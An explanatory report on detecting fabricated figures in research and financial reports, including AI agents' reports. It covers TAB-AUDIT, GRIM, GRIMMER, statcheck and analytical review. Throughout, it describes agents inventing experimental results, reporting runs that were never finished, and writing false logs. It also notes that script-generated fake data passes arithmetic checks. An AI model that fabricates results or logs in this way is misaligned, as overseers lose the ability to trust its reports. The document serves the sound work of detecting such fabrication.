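The group later had a newer model, GPT-4o, invent 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*). They ran 304 tests, about 25 per set, and found 103 signs of fabrication. Mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations between variables each came up 12 times. Nine of the signs were errors in calculating ages, and only seven were repetitive last digits.

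The researchers then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding the faults and produced 12 more sets. The tests found 14 signs of fabrication in these, and four of the sets passed as authentic. Twelve real data sets would have produced about 15 flags if each test wrongly flagged sound data 5% of the time, so by this rough comparison the new sets looked no more suspicious than real data. But the comparison makes the fabricated data look better than it should, because some checks, such as the one for weekend visits, should rarely flag real clinic data. Some of the new sets also still had suspiciously shaped distributions.

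Most of the faults in these data sets were mismatches between fields. A first name limits the likely sex, a date fixes the day of the week, and a birth date fixes the age. An invented ledger could have similar faults, such as an invoice dated before the supplier existed, though these experiments tested only medical data. The checks need individual records, because a report that gives only the average age and the average result for each operation would hide nearly everything that Wilkinson, Lu and Wjst found.

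### How TAB-AUDIT scores a paper's tables

Many reports print only summary tables. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) describe a detector that uses only these tables. They developed it on FabTab, their collection of 1,215 human-written and 1,173 model-written papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

To make the invented papers, Huang and colleagues gave a model a template and the abstracts of several recent papers on one topic, and had it write a complete new paper with tables of results. The topics and the earlier work it cited were real, but the model ran no experiments. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the papers. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which were kept out of the training data to test the detector on a newer model. The invented tables are hard to tell from real ones by eye. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables, half of them invented, reached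 an AUROC of 0.66.

The detector first converts each table into three plain-text versions. The first is the complete table. The second keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The third keeps only the numbers and puts spaces between their digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".

A second language model, the observer, then reads each version and predicts every token (a word, part of a word or digit) from those before it. If *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then

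perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*).

Text that the observer predicts well has low perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the observer's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The next step compares the digits with the labels. With *z* as the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the masked text,

mismatch = sign(*z*) × log(1 + |*z*|).

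If the digits had a perplexity of 20 and the labels 8, *z* would be 12 and the mismatch about 2.56. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. Huang and colleagues reason that a model can easily imitate the labels of a results table, because its training data contains thousands of them, but has to produce the values without an experiment. They found that the mismatch tended to be larger in the invented papers.

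The detector also measures each table's shape, including its number of rows and columns, and computes statistics from its values. On average, some of these statistics differ clearly between people and models.

| Average over tables | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in which one number is about the difference between two others | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% | 22% |
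| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% | 56% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues interpret these differences as signs that invented tables are too tidy and that their numbers are less often related by arithmetic than those in real tables. A real table might give two scores and the improvement between them, such as 81.0, 84.5 and 3.5.

The size of a table also affects three of the four measures. A column with two different numbers always rises or falls, while a column of four numbers in random order does so one time in 12. In a table of four numbers, the most common value makes up at least a quarter of the table. A row of eight numbers contains 56 groups of three that could fit a subtraction by chance, while a row of four contains four. If GPT-4o writes smaller tables than people do, some of its apparent tidiness comes from table size.

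Finally, the detector takes the median of each feature over all the tables in a paper, and a classifier turns the medians into one score. A single invented table among several real ones therefore has little effect on the score. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that about 5% of the human papers in a validation set would score above it. There were only 51 of these papers, so the cut-off depends on the two or three with the highest scores.

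### Results on older and newer models

The last column of this table applies the precision formula to a pile of papers of which 5% are invented.

| Invented papers by | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 5% invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% | 18% |

If GPT-5.2 had invented 50 of 1,000 papers, the detector would flag about 11 invented papers and 51 sound ones. It would miss the other 39 invented papers, so a paper that passed would be only slightly less likely to be invented than before the test (4.2%, compared with 5%).

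The AUROC is still fairly high, at 0.883, because most human papers score low. But a strict cut-off depends on the few human papers that score highest, and most GPT-5.2 papers score below those.

The detection rate also varies widely with the set-up. A simpler version of the detector, which used only the perplexities and the mismatch, caught 9.6% of GPT-5.2 papers when Llama3-8B was the observer, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. In a supplementary experiment with different training and test samples, the same version caught 89.8% but wrongly flagged 14.9% of human papers. At 5% prevalence, about 24% of its flags would be correct.

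The false-alarm rate also varies with the kind of paper. Huang and colleagues ran their best detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in the field. At a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, it would have flagged about 79 papers if all of them were sound, but it flagged 17. Peer-reviewed conference papers evidently score differently from the recent preprints they used to set the cut-off, so an auditor would have to measure the false-alarm rate again for each new kind of report. Huang and colleagues accuse nobody of fabrication and treat the 17 papers as candidates for manual review.

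Two examples from FabTab suggest why GPT-5.2 is harder to catch. One paper by GPT-4o has a table with only two rows, in which a "Proposed Framework" beats a baseline on both measures. The detector gave that paper a score of 0.9992 out of 1. A paper by GPT-5.2 scored 0.75, and one of its tables compares four versions of a system that answers questions in English and Chinese using documents in either language.

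| System | English–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | Chinese–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (no retrieval) | 54.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| RAG | 67.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| RAG + LangControl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| ReaL-RAG | 68.4 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

All four averages are correct after rounding. Every column rises from top to bottom, which looks a little too regular, but researchers often list systems from worst to best.

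### Invented, or only written by a machine?

FabTab contains only two of the four combinations that an auditor would want to compare.

| | Measured results | Invented results |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1,215 papers | None |
| Written by a language model | None | 1,173 papers |

The two groups differ in who wrote the papers and in whether anyone ran the experiments. A detector can therefore do well on FabTab by recognising how language models lay out a table. Huang and colleagues tested groups of features separately on the GPT-4o papers, and the results suggest that recognising layout accounts for much of the success. The rows below use logistic regression, a simpler classifier than the random forest, and GPT-2 as the observer where one is needed.

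| Features | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.986 | 85.6% | 3.0% |
| Table shape only | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| Statistics of the numbers only | 0.950 | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Perplexity of the labels only | 0.850 | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| Mismatch only | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |

A detector that uses only the shape of the tables does nearly as well as the full detector, though the number of rows and columns does not show whether anyone measured the values. One that uses only the labels, with every number masked, also does much better than chance. The mismatch, which Huang and colleagues present as their key feature, is the weakest of the group, reaching only 0.794 even with the best observer. It can also rise even if the numbers are unchanged. If a model writes more conventional labels than people do, the perplexity of the labels falls and the gap widens.

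Statistics computed from the numbers are more promising. Some depend on table size, but the number of decimal places does not, and an agent that copies results from a log may well keep more decimals than one that makes them up. FabTab can't show whether this is true, because it has no tables in which a language model reports real results.

A language model writes every report an auditor receives from an agent, whether honest or invented. If the detector responded only to machine authorship, it would flag both kinds at the same rate. Its precision would then equal the share of invented reports, 5% in the example above, and a flagged report would be no more likely to be invented than any other.

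A fairer test would have one agent write all the papers with the same template, but run the experiments for only some of them. The 800 agent runs that Fei and colleagues examined could be used for a first version of this test, since their judge had already marked which reports contained invented results. Until someone makes such a comparison, the 93.3% and 21.8% are detection rates for machine-invented papers among human ones, and the false-alarm rate on honest agent reports is unknown.

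## Checking a report's arithmetic against itself

The auditor looks for numbers that constrain each other, such as a total and its parts, and tests whether they can all be true. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the report, so arithmetic checks avoid the main problem with TAB-AUDIT, which may detect machine authorship instead of fabrication.

### Totals, percentages and repeated figures

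The auditor has to allow for rounding, since three equal shares of 33.3% add up to only 99.9%. Each rounded figure can be off by half a unit in its last place, and so can the printed total, so rounding alone can make the sum of *k* figures differ from the printed total by up to (*k* + 1)/2 units. For ten expense lines in whole millions of dollars, rounding could explain a gap of $5 million but not one of $8 million. A false entry that moves the sum by $3 million could therefore go undetected.

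Recomputed changes need the same allowance for rounding, especially when the numbers are small. Suppose an agent writes that its method cut the error rate by a third, from 0.4% to 0.3%. The printed figures give a cut of a quarter. But 0.4% could have been rounded from anything between 0.35% and 0.45%, and 0.3% from anything between 0.25% and 0.35%, so the real cut could be anywhere from zero to 44%, and the claim of a third passes the check.

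The auditor can also compare the same figure wherever it appears in a report. EY's *Points of Attack* (2025), a report by the accounting firm's Canadian branch on loyalty scheme fraud, estimates in its executive summary that the world's loyalty points are worth more than $200 billion and that 30% to 50% of them go unused. On a total of $200 billion, that is $60 billion to $100 billion in unused points. Six pages later, the report puts unused points alone at over $200 billion, which would require a total of at least $400 billion even if half go unused. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by the AI-detection company GPTZero, pointed out the conflict along with many references that did not exist. EY Canada withdrew the report in May 2026.

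The writer, human or machine, probably attached one figure to two different quantities. Both statements could be true, since a market of $500 billion also exceeds $200 billion, but hardly anyone would describe it that way. The check can't show which version is right, or whether either is. The accounting manager Abdul Ghani writes that an analytical review would have exposed the error, but comparing two pages was enough to find it.

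Other figures in the report are inconsistent. Fraudulent redemptions in the US come to $3.1 billion on one page and about $1 billion a year on another, though these figures come from two sources that may have measured different things. But the report gives two different periods for the same statistic, an 89% rise in loyalty fraud, which it first dates "since 2019" and later between 2018 and 2019.

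Finding pairs of numbers that describe the same quantity is slow by hand, because a report with 147 numbers contains 10,731 possible pairs and few of them match. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to discard pairs of table entries that are unlikely to match in meaning, and a second to examine the rest.

### The GRIM test

Some reported averages are impossible given the number of items averaged. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check for such errors in averages of whole numbers (GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). The check works on accuracy scores when each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. For example, an agent cannot have scored 81.8% on 200 questions, because 163 right answers give 81.5% and 164 give 82%.

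1. Multiply the score by the number of questions: 0.818 × 200 = 163.6.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 164.
3. Divide by the number of questions and round as the report does: 164/200 = 82.0%.
4. Compare the result with the reported score. They differ, so the score is impossible.

With 163 correct answers the score would be 81.5%, one half-point step lower, so 81.8% cannot occur.

To see how often the test catches an invented score, consider the range that a rounded score covers. A printed 81.8% stands for anything from 81.75% up to 81.85%, or between 163.5 and 163.7 correct answers out of 200. That range is 0.2 wide. If the digits of an invented score are random, a range of that width has a 20% chance of containing a whole number, so the test catches 80% of such inventions. With *N* questions and scores given to one decimal place,

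share caught = 1 − *N*/1,000.

At 1,000 questions the range is 1 wide and always contains a whole number, so every score passes. The test can rule out some scores again if they are reported to more decimal places.

| Questions | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| 500 | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
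| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check is stronger when it covers several scores. If an agent made up five scores on 200 questions using random digits, all five would pass only about three times in 10,000. But invented digits may not be random, and an agent that prefers round figures such as 82.5% would still pass.

False alarms mostly come from using the wrong number of items. A score of 81.8% is impossible with 200 questions, but if two questions crashed and the agent left them out, 162 correct answers out of 198 round to 81.8%. So do 491 out of 600, if the agent averaged three runs. The test does not apply if the questions carried partial credit. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts how a critic flagged averages as impossible in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The researchers replied that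 each score combined two or three ratings, and some of the averages were possible with the larger denominator.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 psychology articles, of which 71 contained suitable data. In 36 of the 71, at least one average appeared impossible. They requested the data for the 21 most serious cases and could check nine. All nine contained reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind the test is designed to detect. The causes they describe include misstated sample sizes, missing answers and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells.

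An impossible average is therefore good evidence of an error, but it does little to show fabrication. If 5% of papers contained invented averages and the test caught them all, but half of the other papers also failed, only about 10% of the failing papers would contain invented averages. Agents that copy results by script may make fewer errors than psychologists, which would make a failure stronger evidence of fabrication, but nobody has measured their error rate.

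### Standard deviations

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. As scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to a software package for these checks, explains, the GRIMMER test asks whether any set of whole numbers could produce both the reported average and the reported SD. If *N* values have the total *S*, and their squares have the total *Q*, then

SD² = (*Q* − *S*²/*N*) / (*N* − 1).

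*Q* has to be a whole number. It also has to be odd if *S* is odd and even if *S* is even, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even.

Suppose an agent reports that ten people rated its work from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.4 and an SD of 1.10. The total, *S*, must be 34, so *S*²/*N* is 115.6. An SD printed as 1.10 lies between 1.095 and 1.105, which puts the sum of the squared ratings, *Q*, between 126.39 and 126.59. No whole number lies in that range, so the ratings cannot exist as described. The nearest possible SDs are 1.07 and 1.17. Some software divides by *N* instead of *N* − 1, so the auditor should try both. Dividing by *N* puts *Q* between 127.59 and 127.81, which is also impossible.

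The average passes the GRIM test because any average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. The problem is detectable from the SD only because the group is small and the SD is reported to two decimal places. The same method works for the number of questions an agent answered correctly in each of several runs.

### Recomputing p-values

Many research papers report three numbers for a statistical test: a test statistic such as *t*, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A program can recompute the p-value from the other two numbers.

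The program statcheck tests whether a reported p-value matches its test statistic and degrees of freedom, for results in the standard format used in psychology. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) gives an example with *t* = 1.96 and 30 degrees of freedom. The unrounded *t* could be from 1.955 to 1.965, so the p-value must lie between 0.0587 and 0.0600. A reported value of 0.059 passes, but 0.049 would be a *gross* inconsistency because it turns a non-significant result into a significant one.

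Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that the papers called significant. This could be due to deliberate misreporting or to authors rechecking only the results that disappoint them.

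*The validity of the tool statcheck* found that the program flagged between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results, depending on the settings, and correctly passed at least 96% of consistent ones. Because most reported p-values are consistent, even a low error rate among them can produce many false alarms relative to the number of real inconsistencies. In a comment below Nuijten's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), a reader gives the counts from one sample as 29 hits, 19 false alarms and 5 misses. The program therefore caught 85% of the inconsistent results in that sample, but only 60% of its flags were correct.

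Legitimate corrections cause many of the false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to compensate, and *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) argues that the program flags papers that do this properly but passes papers that should have made the correction and didn't. One-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction only, also cause false alarms. A result of *t* = 2.09 with 18 degrees of freedom is significant in a one-tailed test but just misses significance in a two-tailed one. The program has an option to search the paper for words such as "one-tailed".

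Combining the tests can help distinguish a typing error from a more serious problem. Brown and Heathers give an example with two groups of 44 people, average scores of 5.36 and 4.77, and *t* = 2.31. If the writer mistypes the first average as 5.63, that average fails the GRIM test, but the printed *t* still matches the original 5.36. If the printed *t* is instead 3.36, it matches the impossible average of 5.63. Software that worked from the real data would not give that result, so someone may have calculated *t* from a false average.

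### Letting software run the checks

A computer can easily do the arithmetic, but finding the right numbers is harder. The original statcheck finds only about 61% of test results because it misses those that aren't in the standard format. Pleunes used a language model to extract the numbers and ordinary code to do the calculation. In articles whose web versions contained all the results, this method found 98.4% of them, and its verdicts were 97% to 99% accurate. The same approach worked poorly for the GRIM test because the average and the sample size were often in different parts of the paper, and the model could not reliably identify whether the data were whole numbers.

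*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) found a similar gap when comparing the numbers its system extracted from medical papers with experts' labels. The system got 21 of 22 p-values right, but only 10 of 16 percentages and 19 of 30 confidence intervals. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because many labeled passages contained several numbers. An auditor who can ask the agent for its tables as data files avoids most of these extraction errors.

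The best evidence on false alarms in checks of company accounts comes from *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026). Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and made copies with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. A program with 15 fixed rules, such as that assets equal liabilities plus equity, caught 52.8% of the altered statements and flagged none of the sound ones. It raised no false alarms partly because Panda had prepared the sound statements to satisfy these rules. Whether the program caught a change depended on which figure Panda had changed, and hardly at all on the size of the change. With 30 rules, the program flagged every statement, whether altered or sound.

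The extra rules failed because the shortened statements listed only some of the items that make up each total. Cisco's listed cash, receivables and inventory came to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion.

Language models made the same mistake. Panda gave them a checklist of relationships to test, and nine of 14 runs, each with a different model, flagged between 95% and 100% of the sound statements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. Their successors may do better. Panda found that in 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model had calculated correctly but treated a harmless gap as an error. The checklist may have encouraged this, since it described the totals in simplified form.

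Claude Sonnet 4 did far better, finding all 62 errors with no false alarms. But many of the altered figures had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79% of the errors. No false alarms in 43 statements is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.2%. At that rate, if 5% of statements were bad, only about a third of the flagged statements would be bad.

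Models that write general reviews tend to err in the other direction, by missing contradictions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and had two open models review the papers. When a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results, Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected the contradiction in 1% to 3% of cases and Pixtral-Large in 20% to 36%. Telling the models to compare the abstract with the tables, among other checks, raised the detection rate across all error types from 12.1% to 22.2%.

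A dedicated checker can be more precise. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a language model that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported, which were not limited to arithmetic, and confirmed 83.2%, so about one in six was a false alarm. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) checks totals, percentages, sample sizes and agreement between text and tables. In a trial on 27 papers, another model classified 60% of a sample of its findings as false alarms, but most of the tool's findings concerned references, so its false-alarm rate for arithmetic is unknown.

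### What a pass means

As Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, these checks test only whether a report's numbers agree with each other. Selectively reported results pass because the sums don't include the omitted ones. A misattributed number passes unless it makes a total wrong or conflicts with another mention of the same quantity.

Agents can pass these checks without intending to. If an agent's script simulates 200 answers and counts the correct ones, the score always passes the GRIM test. If the script also computes the averages, SDs and p-values, they are all consistent with each other. Huang and colleagues note that the GRIM test and statcheck were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. The tests are more likely to catch an agent that types invented figures directly into a table.

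Honest work can also fail this check. In one of the data sets that Brown and Heathers received, the measurements were real but the printed average was wrong. The software had rounded 8.4448 to 8.445, and the author then rounded that to 8.45 instead of 8.44.

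## Analytical review: comparing a figure with an independent expectation

Arithmetic checks can't expose fake measurements that a script generated and then added up correctly. To detect these, the auditor needs information from outside the report, which an analytical review uses.

### The procedure in the auditing standards

Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 520. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published the British and Irish edition, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009). Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 2305*, from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The procedure is much the same in both standards.

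1. Form an expectation of the figure from reliable data and a relationship that should hold.
2. Decide how large a difference to accept without further investigation.
3. Compare the reported figure with the expectation.
4. Investigate any larger difference.

The second step comes before the third so that the auditor can't pick a tolerance that excuses the difference. The tolerance depends mainly on materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader, and it should be smaller where the risk of error is higher. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, a proposed revision of ISA 520 would cap the tolerance at "performance materiality", which auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they miss. The international board that writes the ISAs has asked for responses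 to its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) by December 15.

Auditors investigate a difference by asking managers to explain it and checking the explanation against other evidence. If nobody can explain the difference, the auditors have to test the figure another way. Managers can adjust the accounts to preserve the expected relationships, so the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone "not well suited to detecting fraud".

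### What makes an expectation precise

An expectation is useful only if its margin of error is smaller than the misstatement the auditor hopes to find. The FRC gives rent from an apartment building as a good example. Fifty apartments at $1,500 a month would bring in $900,000 a year if they were always full. If between 4% and 6% are usually empty, the auditor should expect $846,000 to $864,000, a margin of about 1% either way.

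Profit margins give a less precise expectation. Suppose a shop's goods cost it $600,000, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods, is usually between 38% and 42%. Its revenue could then be between about $968,000 and $1,034,000. The comparison might support other evidence, but it could easily miss a $30,000 error.

Some figures, such as spending on advertising or repairs, are hard to predict with any method because managers can put the spending off. A broad comparison can also hide errors that cancel out, such as sales overstated in one region and understated in another. Comparing monthly or branch figures usually works better than comparing a single annual total.

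### Where the expectation should come from

Under AS 2305, auditors consider whether their data came from outside the company or, failing that, from people not responsible for the figure. In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed a stricter rule, summarised in its *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, that would have barred auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own figure, a mistake known as "circular auditing". By November 2026 the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* no longer listed the project as current work, and AS 2305 remains in effect.

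An auditor can easily make the mistake of checking an agent's figures against the agent's own data. Multiplying the units sold in the agent's spreadsheet by the price in the same spreadsheet will reproduce the agent's revenue figure, even if the sales never happened. The units should come from the warehouse or the delivery company, and the price from signed contracts or a published list. A second copy of the same model is not an independent source either, because both copies were trained on the same text and may produce the same plausible guess.

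The agent's explanations need checking too. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, gives an example from Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute. Schnoor asked an AI tool whether a financial model contained links to other files. The tool sometimes gave the wrong answer and acknowledged the mistake only after Schnoor pointed out the links.

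### Predicting revenue

Suppose an agent reports that a company had revenue of $6.3 million last quarter. The delivery company's records show 40,000 units shipped. The list price is $150, and contracts suggest an average discount of 4%, so the auditor expects

40,000 × $150 × 0.96 = $5.76 million.

If the shipment count could be off by 1% and the average discount could be from 3% to 5%, revenue should lie between $5.64 million and $5.88 million. An error of $200,000 would matter to the report's readers, so the auditor sets the tolerance at $150,000. The reported figure is $540,000 above the expected amount, which exceeds the tolerance, so it needs an explanation.

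The difference could come from a price rise of about 9%, a service contract that involves no shipments, or next quarter's sales recorded early. The auditor can check the first two against contracts and the third against delivery dates. If none of these explanations holds up, the agent may have made up the number or taken it from the wrong period.

With enough history, the auditor can estimate the relationship by regression, which finds the line that best fits past revenue and shipments. Suppose that 24 earlier months, whose figures the auditor has already checked, give the line

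monthly revenue = $50,000 + $140 × units shipped.

For a month with 14,000 shipments, the line predicts $2.01 million. A 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the real figure 95% of the time, is

prediction ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)²/*S*).

*s* is the typical distance of past months from the line, *n* the number of past months, *x* the new month's shipments and *m* the average of past shipments. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each past month's shipments and *m*. The multiplier *t* is 2.07 for 24 months. If *s* is $60,000 and past shipments averaged 12,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the square root is 1.04 and the interval runs from $1.88 million to $2.14 million. The interval is wider for months with unusually high or low shipments, where the line is less certain.

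If errors around the regression line are normally distributed, adding a false $100,000 to that month's revenue has about a one in three chance of pushing the figure outside the interval. Adding $200,000 has an 86% chance. If the auditor compared only the annual total with the regression, the same $200,000 would have about a 12% chance of pushing the total outside its interval, because the random variation of all 12 months would add up.

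Monthly checks produce more false alarms. A 95% interval wrongly flags one sound month in 20, so nearly half of all sound years would have at least one flagged month. The regression would also be misleading if a new product or pricing plan changed the old relationship.

ICAEW's checklist for AI-made financial models contains simpler checks of the same kind. A forecast should not have a factory making more than its capacity. Depreciation, the gradual write-down of an asset's cost, should not exceed that cost. The reviewer should also look for a "plug", a number inserted only to make the balance sheet balance. With a plug, assets equal liabilities plus equity, but the number may look odd beside the company's real debts or cash. The checklist is based on professional experience and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

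### Did the computer run long enough?

In an experiment, the auditor often can't predict the result but can estimate how much computing it should have taken. Suppose an agent reports an average over 10 seeds, meaning 10 training runs with different random starting points, each lasting 400 epochs. The auditor times an epoch on the same machine and gets 12 seconds. One after another, the runs would take

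10 × 400 × 12 seconds = 48,000 seconds, or about 13.3 hours.

If epochs took between 11 and 13 seconds, the total would be 12.2 to 14.4 hours. The machine's log shows 4.

Four hours is enough for exactly three complete runs, so the agent may have finished three and reported ten. Several innocent explanations are also possible, and each should leave its own traces.

| Possible explanation | What the auditor should find |
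|---|---|
| The machine did four runs at a time, in three batches of 80 minutes | Overlapping start and end times, and enough processors |
| Training stopped early, after an average of 120 epochs | Runs of different lengths, and a setting that makes 400 the maximum |
| Epochs took only 3.6 seconds during the real runs | Shorter gaps between epochs than in the auditor's timing |
| Some of the runs took place on another machine | A second log covering the missing hours |

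If the auditor had taken the 12 seconds from the agent's report, the comparison would again be partly circular. The log should also come from the machine itself, since an agent can write a false log as easily as a false result.

This check can only flag runs that took less computing time than expected. Taking more is not suspicious, because agents often rerun jobs that crash. The expected amount of computing also doesn't show that the reported scores came from those runs, since an agent could train all ten models and still change the average.

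File sizes allow a similar check. The instructions for detecting cheating in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, include looking for saved models with plausible sizes and timestamps. A model with 100 million parameters takes up about 400 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, or 200 at two. A 5-megabyte file can't hold the whole model, though it might legitimately contain a small part that the agent retrained.

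An agent can log many steps without doing any analysis. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the earth sciences, describes one that retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it. The system now fails any run in which an agent retrieves data three or more times but computes no statistics.

### How many errors auditors find this way

Since 1982 auditors have consistently credited analytical review with first identifying more than 40% of the errors they find. One field study covered 281 errors from 152 audits, each error large enough to require changes to the accounts. Analytical review and conversations with the client alerted auditors to a large proportion of them. Many of the errors came from inexperienced staff or from recording income and costs in the wrong period.

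These figures are shares of the errors that auditors found, not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. If they found 100 errors, 40 of them by analytical review, and missed another 100, analytical review would have caught 20% of the total. Auditors also use analytical review at the planning stage, before most other tests, so it may get credit for errors that a later test would have caught anyway. Accidental errors may also be easier to catch than fabricated figures, because a clerk who forgets an invoice is not trying to keep the accounts looking normal.

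Simulations avoid the first problem because the researchers plant the errors themselves. Law and Willett found in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors* that noisier data made errors harder to detect, and that modelling the business in more detail seemed to offset some of that effect. Neither kind of study involved accounts written by agents.

### Invented experiments compared with real ones

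Hartgerink and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019). They paid researchers to invent data for well-known psychology experiments, with a bonus for the data that were hardest to detect as fake, and compared the invented data with real data from large international projects.

The first experiment concerned anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned in a question to pull people's estimates towards it. Thirty-nine psychology researchers each invented averages and standard deviations for answers to four anchoring questions, one of which asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York. They used a spreadsheet that showed immediately whether their numbers supported the required result. The real data came from 36 laboratories.

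The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Twenty-eight researchers each invented average response times and standard deviations for 25 people, and Hartgerink and colleagues compared these with 21 real data sets. The table gives the AUROC of each kind of test.

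| Test | Anchoring (summary figures) | Stroop (figures for each person) |
|---|---|---|
| First digits | Not tested | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Last digits | Not tested | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| p-values for effects that should be absent | 0.50 and 0.52 | Not tested |
| Whether standard deviations vary too little | 0.76 and 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Correlations between figures | Not tested | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Size of the main effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |

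The digit tests failed to distinguish invented data from real data. Average response times fall in a narrow range, so the real ones don't follow the first-digit law, and the invented ones followed it more closely. On these averages, the first-digit test flagged all 28 invented sets and all 21 real ones. The last-digit test did no better than chance, because the researchers' invented digits were about as evenly distributed as the real ones.

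Effect size distinguished invented data from real data much better. In the anchoring data, the median effect was 0.89 in the invented sets and 0.66 in the real ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the Stroop data, only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the real ones. People who invent a result apparently tend to make it too strong. An auditor can check for this in an analytical review by comparing a claimed effect with those measured by other laboratories.

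The variance test needs more care. It separated the Stroop sets perfectly, but only when the researchers compared invented sets with real ones. Every set had a p-value of 0.006 or less, so an auditor using the usual 5% cut-off would have flagged all of them, including the real ones. In the anchoring study, the original version of the test assumed that very different questions had equally variable answers, and it performed at best slightly better than chance. The scores in the table come from versions that Hartgerink and colleagues tried after seeing this result, so they are probably better than the test would achieve on new data.

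Even those versions caught only 9 of the 39 invented anchoring sets at a strict cut-off, though they flagged none of the 36 real ones. With so few real sets, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.7%. At that rate, if 5% of reports were bad, only about 11% of the flagged reports would be bad.

Crone, in *Can Statistical Methods Reliably Detect Fraudulent Data?*, found a similar pattern in published work. Effects were noticeably larger in retracted psychology articles than in legitimate ones. P-value tests, GRIM and GRIMMER did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

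Published results are a poor source of expectations, though, because journals prefer strong effects. An auditor who relies on them will expect effects that are too large, so exaggerated fabricated results will look normal. Hartgerink and colleagues recommend using large replication projects instead, which report their results whether or not the effects are strong. For an agent's claim about a new training method, the best comparison would be independent attempts to reproduce that method, including failed ones.

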